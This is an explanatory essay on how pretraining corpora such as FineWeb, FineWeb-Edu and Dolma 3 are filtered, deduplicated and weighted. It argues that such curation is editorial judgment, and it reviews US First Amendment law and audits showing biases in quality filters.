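# Choosing the text that language models learn from: pretraining data curation as editorial judgment, and how to govern it legitimately

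## How training text is collected, filtered and weighted

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, which adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions on an enormous body of text called the corpus. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and recent corpora hold several trillion. Nobody could read that much, so developers use software to gather web pages, papers and code, discard most of them and repeat some of what remains. Curation is the set of decisions people make about this process: what to collect, what to filter out, which duplicates to remove and how much each source should count.

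*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar et al., 2024) divides every method of curation into two parts. A utility function gives each document a score, such as the likelihood that it is a Wikipedia article. A selection mechanism then uses that score to decide what to do with the document, for instance keeping it only if it scores above 0.9. Someone has to choose both what the score measures and where to set the cut-off. The method is called filtering if it can only keep or drop documents, and mixing if it can also show the model a document several times.

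Text can also affect a model's answers after pretraining. In post-training, the developer uses much less text to teach the pretrained model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens and post-trained on 45 billion, less than one percent as many. In retrieval, the system looks up documents while it answers, without learning from them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the term "closed book" for answering from the model's parameters alone. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3 got 29.9% right that way, against 44.5% for a system that could look things up. Current systems often search routinely, and Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*,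 from December 2026, presents a small model trained entirely in simulated search environments. An operator can replace a retrieved source within a day, whereas changing the effect of pretraining text on the parameters requires training the model again.

### From web crawl to candidate text

Most published recipes for training data start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a foundation has been adding to since 2007. Albalak and colleagues put its size at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with three to five billion more added each month. The foundation decides where its crawler goes, so it makes the first choice about which text to include. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers.

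FineWeb is one of the best documented corpora built on this archive. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of English text. The team made most decisions by ablation, training more than 70 small models that were identical except for their data and comparing their scores on eight benchmarks of common sense, reasoning and academic knowledge. It kept a filter if the average score rose and the filter did not remove too much text. The team had chosen benchmarks on which models this small gave stable results above chance, and that choice largely determined which filters it kept.

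The steps ran roughly as follows.

A web page arrives as code, with menus, adverts and legal notices around the main text, which has to be extracted. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but the team found too much clutter in it. After inspecting the output of several tools, the team chose an open-source extractor called trafilatura, and an ablation supported the choice.

Penedo and colleagues removed adult sites with an existing blocklist of web addresses. They then used a small classifier to estimate how likely each page was to be in English, and kept pages that scored at least 0.65. Some corpora also filter by word, such as C4, an older Google corpus that drops any page containing even one entry from a list of "bad words". Penedo and colleagues adopted several other C4 rules but do not mention testing this one.

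**Rule-based filters** check surface features such as word counts and repeated characters. The team took its first rules, including their thresholds, from the corpus DeepMind built for its Gopher model. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these rules, the blocklist and the language filter. After removing duplicates, the team added most of C4's rules, such as discarding pages with placeholder text or curly brackets. It left out the C4 rule that raised scores most, which deletes every line without closing punctuation, because that rule alone removed around 30% of the tokens. The team replaced it with a milder rule that drops pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation, and added two rules against duplicated and very short lines. These three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about one percentage point.

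**Removal of duplicates.** The same text turns up on many sites and in many snapshots. The team's program reduces each document to 112 numerical fingerprints of its five-word sequences, sorts them into 14 groups of eight, and treats two documents as duplicates if all eight fingerprints in any one group agree. For documents with similarity *s*, the probability of a match is

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 77% at a similarity of 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. The program keeps one document from each cluster of matches, chosen at random.

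The scope of the search for duplicates mattered more than the FineWeb team had expected. Removing duplicates across all snapshots cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens but barely improved the models. In one old snapshot, the 10% of the text that remained was worse than the 90% removed, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens, and later rules reduced that to 15 trillion. A page that recurs across snapshots can thus appear in FineWeb many times and get extra weight without anyone having judged that it deserves it.

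### Quality and harm filters

Rules of this kind catch gibberish but do little to identify pages worth learning from. For that, developers use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each document, and drop the documents with low scores. FineWeb-Edu, the educational subset of FineWeb, shows how developers build one.

Penedo and colleagues began by using a larger model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to rate a random sample of pages for educational value from 0 to 5. Published figures for the sample's size range from 450,000 to 500,000 pages. Under the team's instructions, a page earns one point for giving some basic information on an educational topic, another for addressing elements pertinent to education, and a third for being coherent and introducing concepts relevant to school curricula. The fourth and fifth points go to pages that resemble a textbook chapter and suit grade-school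 teaching especially well. None of the five criteria covers the page's accuracy. The team aimed the scale at grade-school and middle-school knowledge to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages.

Running a 70-billion-parameter model over 15 trillion tokens would have cost too much, so the team trained a much smaller one to copy the ratings. It is a linear regression on top of an existing embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers. On pages held back from training, its keep-or-drop decisions reached an F1 score of 82%, measured against Llama's ratings rather than human ones. F1 combines the share of kept pages that Llama had rated at least 3 with the share of pages rated at least 3 that the smaller model kept.

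The cut-off was a separate decision. Hugging Face's online report, *FineWeb*, explains that thresholds above 3 improved scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning but substantially lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. The team chose 3, which removed 92% of FineWeb and left 1.3 trillion tokens. It also released a version with a threshold of 2, which kept 5.4 trillion. In a larger ablation, the threshold of 3 raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of science questions.

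The choice of rating model also mattered. According to Hugging Face's dataset card, *fineweb edu*, the team also tried two Mixtral models, one of which scored text noticeably more generously, and a "jury" that averaged their ratings with Llama's. Training on text selected by the jury gave worse results, so the team used only Llama's ratings.

The sample rows on the same card show some of the pages that pass, including NASA's astronomy picture of the day and an account of nuclear power in France. Another page, which scored 3.125, presents the "Chinese pregnancy calendar" as a way to learn the sex of an unborn child. A travel page about Croatia passed with a score of 2.53 because the team rounds scores to whole numbers before applying the threshold.

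Harm filters similarly score text for toxicity or sexual content, though practice varies. DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages from Gopher's corpus, and Ai2 used rules and classifiers to filter toxic text from its original Dolma corpus. For FineWeb, Hugging Face relied on the site blocklist and avoided toxicity classifiers, citing their record of wrongly marking text related to particular social identities as toxic. Separate filters handle personal data. FineWeb masks email and public IP addresses. For Ai2's collection of academic PDFs, human annotators identified types of document that their authors never meant to make public, such as bank statements, and Ai2 used language models to find them.

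### How much each source counts

Filtering leaves a pool of usable text. The developer must still decide how much of the training to spend on each part of it. The mixture weight of a source is its share of the training tokens, and it need not match the source's share of the pool. What the weight means in practice depends on how much text the source has to offer:

passes = weight × training tokens ÷ tokens available

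A pass is one complete run through the source. A value of 3 means the model trains on the text three times on average, and a value of 0.5 means it trains on about half of the text, if nothing repeats.

GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 on 300 billion tokens, is the standard historical example of weighting. Filtered Common Crawl contained 410 billion tokens and had a weight of 60%, so training made 0.6 × 300 ÷ 410 = 0.44 passes over it and left out most of its text. English Wikipedia had only 3 billion tokens and a weight of 3%. The same calculation gives 3.0 passes, while *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports 3.4, a gap that rounding in the printed figures can explain. (Rounding cannot fully explain the gap for WebText2, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to, where the calculation gives 3.5 and the paper reports 2.9.) OpenAI wrote that it sampled more often from "datasets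 we view as higher-quality", and it accepted a little overfitting as a result.

A developer can also use the formula to calculate a source's weight from the number of times the model should train on it. For DeepMind's Gopher, *Scaling Language Models* (2021) calculated that Wikipedia needed a weight of 2% for the model to train on all of it once. DeepMind fixed code at 3% so that the model would train mainly on prose but also on some code. It then compared seven combinations of weights for web pages, books and news by their effect on test scores.

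### A current mixture: Dolma 3

Few developers of leading models publish figures like these today, but Ai2 does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents Dolma 3, the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models, from the crawl to the final weights. Ai2 has since released newer models, including the small ones in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), but Dolma 3 remains in use and its figures are unusually complete.

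The web portion of Ai2's Dolma 3 began as 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Blocklists, language identification and rules cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Ai2 then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics and used a classifier to divide each topic into 20 quality bands. The classifier was trained on a different standard of quality from FineWeb-Edu's. Its positive examples were collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, along with answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The *Dolma 3 Pool* contains the text before weighting. The table shows how weighting changed it, and the number of passes over the text is calculated from the token counts.

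| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in training mix | Weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code (GitHub) | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Web pages on mathematics | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
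| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

This mix reverses GPT-3's ranking of sources, repeating mathematics and code but using less than one full pass of the separate Wikipedia source. The figure of 0.55 for web pages is an average. Within each topic, Ai2 discarded the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to seven times. The final mix contains at most 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those collected.

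Ai2 set most of these weights by experiment. It trained many small models (30 million parameters), each on a different random mixture, and measured how well each predicted the correct answers to a set of test questions. It then used a regression to estimate how other mixtures would perform, and chose the one with the best predicted average, subject to a limit on repetition. For web text, the procedure strongly favoured science, mathematics and software. People still chose the list of topics and the repetition limit, and they fixed the ratio of web text to code at 75 to 25 while tuning the mix of programming languages.

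Ettinger and colleagues' most important choice was which tests to use. When they changed the test set to stress question answering, mathematics or coding, their procedure returned a mixture that favoured that skill. *Olmix* (2026), a fuller study of the method, weights the same 24 web topics by how much they help with 52 tasks in mathematics, code and common-sense question answering. Little in this method protects the share of a topic that helps with none of those tasks, even if readers value it for other reasons.

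Pretraining often ends with a shorter stage on more carefully selected text, which Ai2 calls midtraining. For Olmo 3, this stage covers 100 billion tokens. Ai2 tested candidate sources by training briefly on equal parts candidate text and ordinary web text, then comparing the result with a run on web text alone. Ai2 labels more than half of the final selection as synthetic, which mostly means that a language model wrote or rewrote it. Wikipedia has a larger share here than in the earlier stage, since question-and-answer text derived from it makes up 3% of midtraining.

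In this last stage, a source's weight can be far out of proportion to its size. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a corpus of openly licensed and public-domain text, reports that its model Comma trained on 37.7 billion tokens in the final stage. A set of open-access books, included twice, supplied 16% of those tokens. A collection of academic papers fifteen times as large supplied 12%, because only a tenth of it was used.

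Other developers can inherit these decisions when they reuse the data. *SwaFlow* (November 2026) trains a different type of language model on the Dolma 3 mix and keeps Ai2's weighting of the text. It splits the text into tokens differently, so its total is 6.35 trillion tokens instead of 5.93 trillion. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists FineWeb-Edu among its training sources, so a grading scale that Hugging Face wrote in 2024 with schoolchildren in mind helped select the text for another developer's general-purpose model.

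## When choosing training text is an editorial judgment

When Ai2 repeated its mathematics pages and left out much of its ordinary web text, it gave some text more prominence than other text, as a newspaper does when it puts one story on the front page and another on page nine. A choice about what to include, leave out or give prominence is an editorial judgment if someone makes it because of what the material says or how good it is. An engineer who deletes a batch of files because a disk is full is not making an editorial judgment, since the reason has nothing to do with what the files contain. Someone can make an editorial judgment without reading each item or conveying a message.

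The argument that curation is editorial, and that people outside the company have a stake in it, has four premises:

1. The training objective does not settle which text to use.
2. Curators choose text on the merits of its content.
3. Informed people reasonably disagree about those merits.
4. The choice shapes the answers that a large public receives.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough to meet the definition. Premises 3 and 4 are why outsiders have a stake in the choice, since a choice doesn't need governing if everyone would make it the same way or if it changes nothing.

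### Benchmarks and the training objective

A model can learn to predict court opinions, song lyrics or keyword spam, and the next-token prediction objective gives no reason to prefer one over another. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025), a copyright study, examined the training decisions behind Pythia, an open-source language model. It found that the developers exercised their discretion in building the dataset, where they combined 22 existing collections and gave extra weight to the high-quality ones.

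An engineer might reply that benchmarks can settle which text to use where the training objective doesn't, so curation looks more like engineering than editorial judgment. Test scores guided most of the decisions behind FineWeb and most of the weights in Dolma 3.

That is a fair description of much of the daily work, but someone also has to choose the benchmarks. Ai2's mixture changed with the test set, and when stricter cut-offs at Hugging Face helped on knowledge but hurt on everyday common sense, the team could not determine from any score which mattered more. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, explain that researchers have to construct both parts of a research "task", the example data and the scoring method. They add that researchers often assume, without saying so, that a gain on one task will carry over to similar ones. In their example, "runs for a long time"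 is clearer praise for a battery-operated toothbrush than for a film, so a system that rates film reviews well may misjudge reviews of electronics. Relying on benchmarks therefore moves the judgment from choosing documents to choosing tests.

Developers also make many choices without testing them on benchmarks. Running a separate experiment for every decision would cost too much, so dataset creators make many of them "without much validation", according to an explainer by GenLaw, a research project on generative AI and law.

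### Judging pages that nobody reads

Nobody at Ai2 could have read the billions of web pages behind Dolma 3, and it seems odd to say that someone judged the merits of a page they never saw.

Editors often judge by rule, however. An editor who decides not to print horoscopes has made an editorial judgment about every horoscope that readers might send in. Hugging Face did the same when it prompted a model to award pages points for relevance to school curricula. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) points out that many filters use another rule, measuring how similar a page is to text that other researchers already consider good, such as Wikipedia. A developer who uses such a filter applies those researchers' judgment to billions of pages.

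The Hugging Face team chose a scoring rule for FineWeb-Edu that had no criterion for accuracy, but nobody there decided that the dataset's page on the "Chinese pregnancy calendar" was reliable. A critic can fairly hold the team responsible for that rule, while the individual page is better described as an error that the rule allowed.

### Whether the disagreement is real

Curators may disagree only because the field is young, and better experiments may lead them to agree. Their practices have already converged somewhat. Most developers now filter for quality, and many look for toxic language and personal data.

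Corpus developers agree much less about what to do with the toxic or explicit text they find. Desai and colleagues compare four well-known corpora. OpenAI used a blocklist of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive content for WebText. The creators of the Pile mostly documented toxic language and left it in. The BigScience workshop, which built ROOTS in 59 languages, dropped documents with a high ratio of flagged terms. Ai2 wrote separate toxicity filters for the different parts of Dolma.

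More data would not fully settle this dispute. GenLaw notes that a model trained on a corpus without toxic text may produce none on its own, but may also summarise a toxic article supplied by a user poorly. An experiment can measure both effects, but the developer still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Toxicity filters also assume that software can recognise toxic language out of context and that everyone would agree on what is toxic. Desai and colleagues conclude that removing documents by word list is "at least partly a decision about who or what matters".

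The premise holds to different degrees for different choices. Few people would defend keeping a page of random characters.

### Whether post-training undoes the choice

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, cites a July 2025 poll in which 60% of Americans, and 74% of those under 30, reported using AI to find information. That audience is large enough for the fourth premise. But it is doubtful whether the pretraining corpus still matters by the time an answer reaches them, because developers can change a model's behaviour in post-training with far less text.

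xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), from a lawsuit against Colorado, gives a simplified example. A pretrained model might name Jokić as the best basketball player because the corpus links his name with the sport more strongly than it does Gilgeous-Alexander's. A developer who prefers Gilgeous-Alexander could train the model further on text that favours him, and the answer would change.

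But the developer in this example has overridden one selection of text with another. xAI itself calls building such datasets "an intensely editorial undertaking". The example also concerns a single question that the developer anticipated. Users ask about many subjects for which nobody has written a correction, and there the developer has to rely on what the model learned in pretraining. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports that models' leanings on US Supreme Court cases closely reflected those of their training data. The strength of such effects is an empirical matter, so this premise is the most conditional of the four.

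### Whether an editor needs a message

A curator may accept all four premises and still object that she never meant to say anything. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* proposes a test that supports her, in which a person is more the author of an output the more predictably it follows from her choices. By this test, curators are weak authors of a model's output because, as GenLaw concedes, researchers mostly do not understand in any detail how decisions about a dataset affect what the model later generates.

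A curator can be an editor even though, as the objection shows, she is not the author of a model's answers. The editor of an anthology can choose poems for their quality without having a thesis about poetry. The definition concerns the reason for a choice, and a preference for textbook-like pages qualifies whether or not the curator has a message. In US law, though, the lack of a message may matter a great deal.

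### Five comparisons

A newspaper editor has a limited number of pages and a data curator has a limited number of training tokens, so both must choose what to leave out. Newspaper readers can see the articles the editor selected, while a chatbot's user sees an answer but not the texts the curator selected. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) observes that older gatekeepers were not neutral either, but that a reader could see the source and, at least in principle, identify the institution behind the choice.

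A librarian acquires books without endorsing them, and Barthold remarks that no one knows exactly which views a library's collection contains. That fits a corpus well. But a library keeps its books apart. A reader who distrusts one can take down another, and a second copy of a book does not alter the text of the rest. In training, extra copies change the mixture from which the model learns everything. (*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* repeats a comparison with religious authorities who settled a canon of scripture. That captures the power to exclude, although such authorities considered works one by one and a quality classifier scores pages by the billion.)

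Desai and colleagues develop the comparison with archivists most fully. Archivists appraise documents, meaning they assess whether each is worth preserving, and this assessment guides the rest of their work. Data curators also appraise texts, mostly by algorithm and to improve a model's performance. In both fields, placing a text in a named, citable collection gives it some authority. Archival scholars also study an archive's "silences", the material missing by chance, circumstance or deliberate omission.

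Desai and colleagues call corpora "informal archives" because the likeness is only partial. Archivists record where material came from, try to keep it in its original order and write guides for users. Most corpora come with little or no such information. An archivist who finds hateful language in a colonial record can consult the people it describes and annotate the record, whereas a curator usually just keeps or drops the page. Rejection by an archive is often more serious, because it may lead to a document's destruction, while a web page that fails a filter can stay online. But a corpus is harder to withdraw. Academic researchers built BookCorpus for a model of sentence similarity, and Google then used it to train its language model BERT. Its creators no longer distribute BookCorpus, but other people still do.

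A content moderator's method is the closest to the curator's, since both use software to apply general standards to huge amounts of text. But a moderator deals with people who submitted their text and may notice when it disappears, and large platforms already have procedures for complaints and appeals. The author of a web page never submitted it to a corpus and normally can't tell whether it passed the filters. A platform can also restore text it removed without retraining a model.

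A search engine's ranking gives some pages prominence, even though its staff have not read them. But it ranks pages in response to a question, and the user can look further down the list. Developers set mixture weights before anyone has asked a question, so search ranking is a better comparison for retrieval than for choosing pretraining data.

### Hard cases

Matching documents to remove duplicates seems to be the clearest example of curation without editorial judgment. The program only checks whether two documents match, so it would treat a forged medical study and a genuine one alike. But deciding how widely to search for matches can involve editorial judgment. Hugging Face narrowed its search because the wider one did little for its models, which was a decision about quality. Recurring pages gained extra weight as a side effect, not because anyone had judged that they deserved it.

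A spam filter is editorial by this definition because it removes pages for being worthless. It raises little concern because hardly anyone disagrees with that judgment. People start to disagree over borderline pages, such as an accurate product review written mainly to earn sales commissions.

OpenAI removed Wikipedia articles from WebText, the corpus for its model GPT-2, because Wikipedia text also appeared in the evaluation data and could have distorted the test results. OpenAI later gave Wikipedia extra weight when it trained GPT-3. An outsider who saw only the list of excluded sources could easily mistake the removal for a low opinion of Wikipedia.

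Sometimes availability determines which text a developer uses. Klonick and DiResta define invisible source skew as the "gradual shaping of an information environment by routine product decisions" about which sources AI companies retrieve, maintain or acquire. In their retrieval example, Reddit's share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from an average of 3.83% to 0.52% in August 2026, by one analytics company's count. Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain why. Their example of a neglected source is Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia. Other AI systems continued to cite it although it had apparently not updated an article since April 24.

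The example from training data is the sale of Spirit Airlines' internal records. On August 14, 2026, the defunct airline named Google's $10 million bid the winner of a bankruptcy auction. The lot included roughly 100 million emails, 500 million Teams messages and 7.5 billion records of passenger transactions. Google promised to have personally identifying information removed before the transfer. When Klonick and DiResta wrote two weeks later, the sale was not final and the flight attendants' union had objected on privacy grounds.

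A functioning company will not hand over its internal email, so the corporate records on the market tend to come from companies that failed. Klonick and DiResta do not claim that a model would generalize from Spirit to every business, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how a buyer would weight the material. Google did judge the records useful for improving its products and models, and any later decision about their weight could be editorial. But the records were for sale because the bankruptcy process exists to recover money for creditors, not because anyone picked a bankrupt airline as the best evidence of how companies work. A corpus can therefore be lopsided even if nobody made a bad editorial judgment, and a review of only filters and weights would miss the cause.

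### What the label does in US law

Critics who call curation editorial usually do so to argue that developers should be accountable for it. In the United States, calling it editorial can also help developers resist regulation, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to interfere with speech, including some editing of other people's speech.

The leading case concerns social media. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could filter, rank and label posts and required them to explain removals to users. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' judgments because neither court had properly weighed the laws' unconstitutional applications against their constitutional ones. It therefore did not finally decide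 whether either law was constitutional.

The majority nevertheless explained how the lower courts should approach the question. Forcing a party to carry someone else's views raises a First Amendment issue "if, though only if" that party is engaged in expressive activity of its own, which the order would alter. The majority relied on earlier rulings that Florida could not make a newspaper print a political candidate's reply, and that Massachusetts could not make parade organisers admit a group whose message they did not want. It drew three general points from these cases:

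- The First Amendment offers protection to those who compile other people's speech into an expressive product of their own.
- They keep that protection even if they include nearly everything and exclude only a few items.
- A government cannot justify interfering merely by wanting a better balance of views.

If a training corpus counts as an expressive product, the last point would be a serious obstacle to any law requiring a balanced corpus.

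Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, argues that selecting training data should count as an editorial choice, as expressive as a newspaper editor's. He thinks a human choice somewhere in the process is enough. xAI takes a similar position in its suit against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination". It contends that every choice in developing its model Grok is an expressive act, and that complying with the law could force it to re-weight training data. However, when xAI describes the technical process of building models, it says developers select pretraining text for quality and diversity, and it applies the word "editorial" to post-training.

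Other lawyers read *Moody* more narrowly. Tom McBrien of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that it covers curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines (*In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, 2024). The Court did not decide whether feeds that only give users what their behaviour suggests they want count as protected expression. A federal judge in *Meta Platforms v. Bonta* has since expressed preliminary doubt that they do, according to Daily Journal's *Is an algorithmic feed speech?* An Illinois suit against TikTok also survived a First Amendment challenge at an early stage, according to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication.

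On McBrien's reading, some parts of curation would have a better claim to First Amendment protection than others. A harm filter that carries out a written policy resembles the content guidelines in *Moody*. A regression that picks whichever data mixture scores best on benchmarks looks more like a feed that maximises engagement. A developer may therefore weaken its position in court by telling critics that benchmarks determined the choice of data, and critics may strengthen the developer's position by insisting that the choice expresses a viewpoint.

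Rulings on language models have come close to the question of whether choosing training text is protected speech, but neither they nor legal scholarship has settled it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide, and a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which she asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a language model decides which content is hateful. The *Garcia* ruling concerned a chatbot's outputs, and the case later settled. xAI's suit against Colorado raises the choice of training data more directly, but the court paused it in April 2026 and suspended enforcement of the challenged law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket listed no ruling on the speech claims as of November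 16. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that training algorithms are probably protected because people write and read them, while a model's weights resemble machine-readable code that an appeals court declined to protect, but a training corpus fits neither description well.

Even full protection would not block every rule. In *Moody*, the Court considered the duty to give reasons separately and asked whether it would unduly burden expression. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that in another xAI suit, over a California law on disclosing training data, a court found the requirement likely lawful as a disclosure in a commercial setting.

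Mei (2026) objects to the direction of these cases, arguing that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting the autonomy of editors. On this account, once a court accepts that content moderation is editorial, rules on it become presumptively unconstitutional. People who share that concern can accept that curators exercise editorial judgment but dispute that, in judging text on its merits, curators also express something of their own. *Moody* requires such expression, which is not part of the definition of editorial judgment. The First Amendment also binds only governments, so it does not prevent a developer from explaining its choices or agreeing to review them.

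## What quality and harm filters keep and remove

Developers usually describe the text they keep as "high quality", which can mean at least five things. The text may be factually reliable, useful for teaching, or formal in style, with the grammar and layout of edited prose. It may resemble a reference corpus, a collection that somebody has already chosen as good text. Or it may be harmless, with nothing hateful or obscene in it.

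A page can have some of these qualities without the others. A polished, formal article can falsely claim that vaccines cause autism. A nurse's blunt forum post about sexually transmitted infections may be accurate and useful, yet contain several words on a blocklist. A poem can be good even though it looks very little like a Wikipedia article.

Engineers often use "quality" in a sixth sense, to mean a page's predicted usefulness in pretraining. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) uses the word this way, and adds that predicted usefulness is only a proxy for benchmark performance. On that view, the five qualities above matter only as clues to which pages will raise a model's scores. The main types of filter rely on different clues.

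| Type of filter | What it computes | Closest sense of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Surface rules (Gopher, C4) | Length, punctuation, repetition | Formal style, by its outward signs |
| Reference classifier (GPT-3) | Whether a page looks more like chosen texts than like ordinary web pages | Resemblance to a reference corpus |
| Educational classifier (FineWeb-Edu) | A prediction of the rating a language model would give | Educational value |
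| Word list (C4) | Whether any listed word appears | Harmlessness, by vocabulary |
| Toxicity classifier (Dolma) | Similarity to comments that people labelled toxic | Harmlessness |

None of these filters measures factual reliability, which would require checking a page's claims or rating its source, as Wikipedia's editors do.

### Resemblance to a reference corpus

OpenAI trained GPT-3's quality filter to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and pages linked from Reddit from ordinary Common Crawl pages. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers, whose writers are similar in age but live in very different places.

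For 968 of the schools, they compared the average score with census and education data. Scores were higher in places that were richer, more urban and better educated. An increase of 14 percentage points in the urban share of the population went with a rise of one point in a school's average score. So did an increase of 17 points in the share of adults with degrees, or a doubling of home values. Each effect is modest, and together the variables explained only 14% of the variation between schools. They do add up when one compares a poor rural district with a wealthy city. (OpenAI used the scores to set the odds of keeping a page, so a low-scoring article could still get in.)

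Subject and voice had larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, with length and pronouns held constant. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by five points, and doubling its length raised it by nine.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with three human standards of quality. They ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated high for factual accuracy and 7,700 from outlets rated low, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the filter's scores barely correlated with the graders' marks (r = 0.12), and the essay question predicted the filter's scores far better than the marks did. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than Pulitzer-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower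 than amateur fan fiction.

The result on news matters most for a curator who cares about truth. The filter could not separate reliable outlets from unreliable ones, even though mainstream journalism was prominent among its examples of good text. A likely reason is that both kinds of outlet write in the style of news.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, extended this kind of audit to 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to identify its topic, its location and, for individuals, the owner's occupation. They then ran ten filters, six for quality and four for identifying English, on another page from the same site. To compare filters, they simulated dropping the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and, separately, keeping only the highest-scoring tenth. A filter whose scores were unrelated to occupation would drop or keep about 10% of each occupational group.

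The GPT-3-style filter dropped 33% of the pages by home inspectors. In the stricter simulation, it kept 38% of those by news correspondents. Classifiers trained on different reference corpora favored different occupations. One trained on Wikipedia alone kept 33% of the pages by sopranos, while one trained on pages linked from Reddit kept 43% of those by game developers. Lucy and colleagues conclude that some quality classifiers work like topic filters.

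The filters did not always favour the powerful. They had expected organisations, which can afford editors, to score higher than individuals, but nearly every filter favoured individuals. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals'. A country's scores also did not depend significantly on its gross domestic product. But pages from Asia scored low on the filters for English, even with topic held constant. One of these filters was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the pages mixed English with another language, and in others the software misclassified English text full of local names as another language.

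Even "resemblance" describes these classifiers only loosely. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this type would give document *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*_ref(*x*) ÷ (*p*_ref(*x*) + *p*_web(*x*))

where *p*_ref and *p*_web are the document's probabilities in the reference corpus and in the ordinary web pool. A document can therefore score well either because it is typical of the reference corpus or because it is very untypical of the web. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on more and more strictly filtered text, the models generally got better at a science quiz. But for most reference corpora, the strictest filtering made them worse at predicting the reference corpus itself. The filter had selected text that helped with the quiz without making the training data more like the texts that supposedly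 defined quality.

### Educational value and Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much the scores of FineWeb-Edu's classifier depend on presentation. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add nothing and stay within about 10% of the original length. They scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two similar classifiers from Nvidia.

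| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected pages that passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses the usual threshold of 3. The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, without explaining why this differs from the 6% in the main text. The 7% may be the Mixtral result, attributed to the better-known classifier by mistake. The 6% is the better figure because the main text reports each classifier separately. The range for all three classifiers is 5% to just over 7%.

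One of the rewritten pages was a customer's review of a tea containing chocolate chips. The new version opens, under a heading, with "A user recently prepared a cup of tea". A schoolchild would learn no more from it than from the original, but its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which is a pass after rounding.

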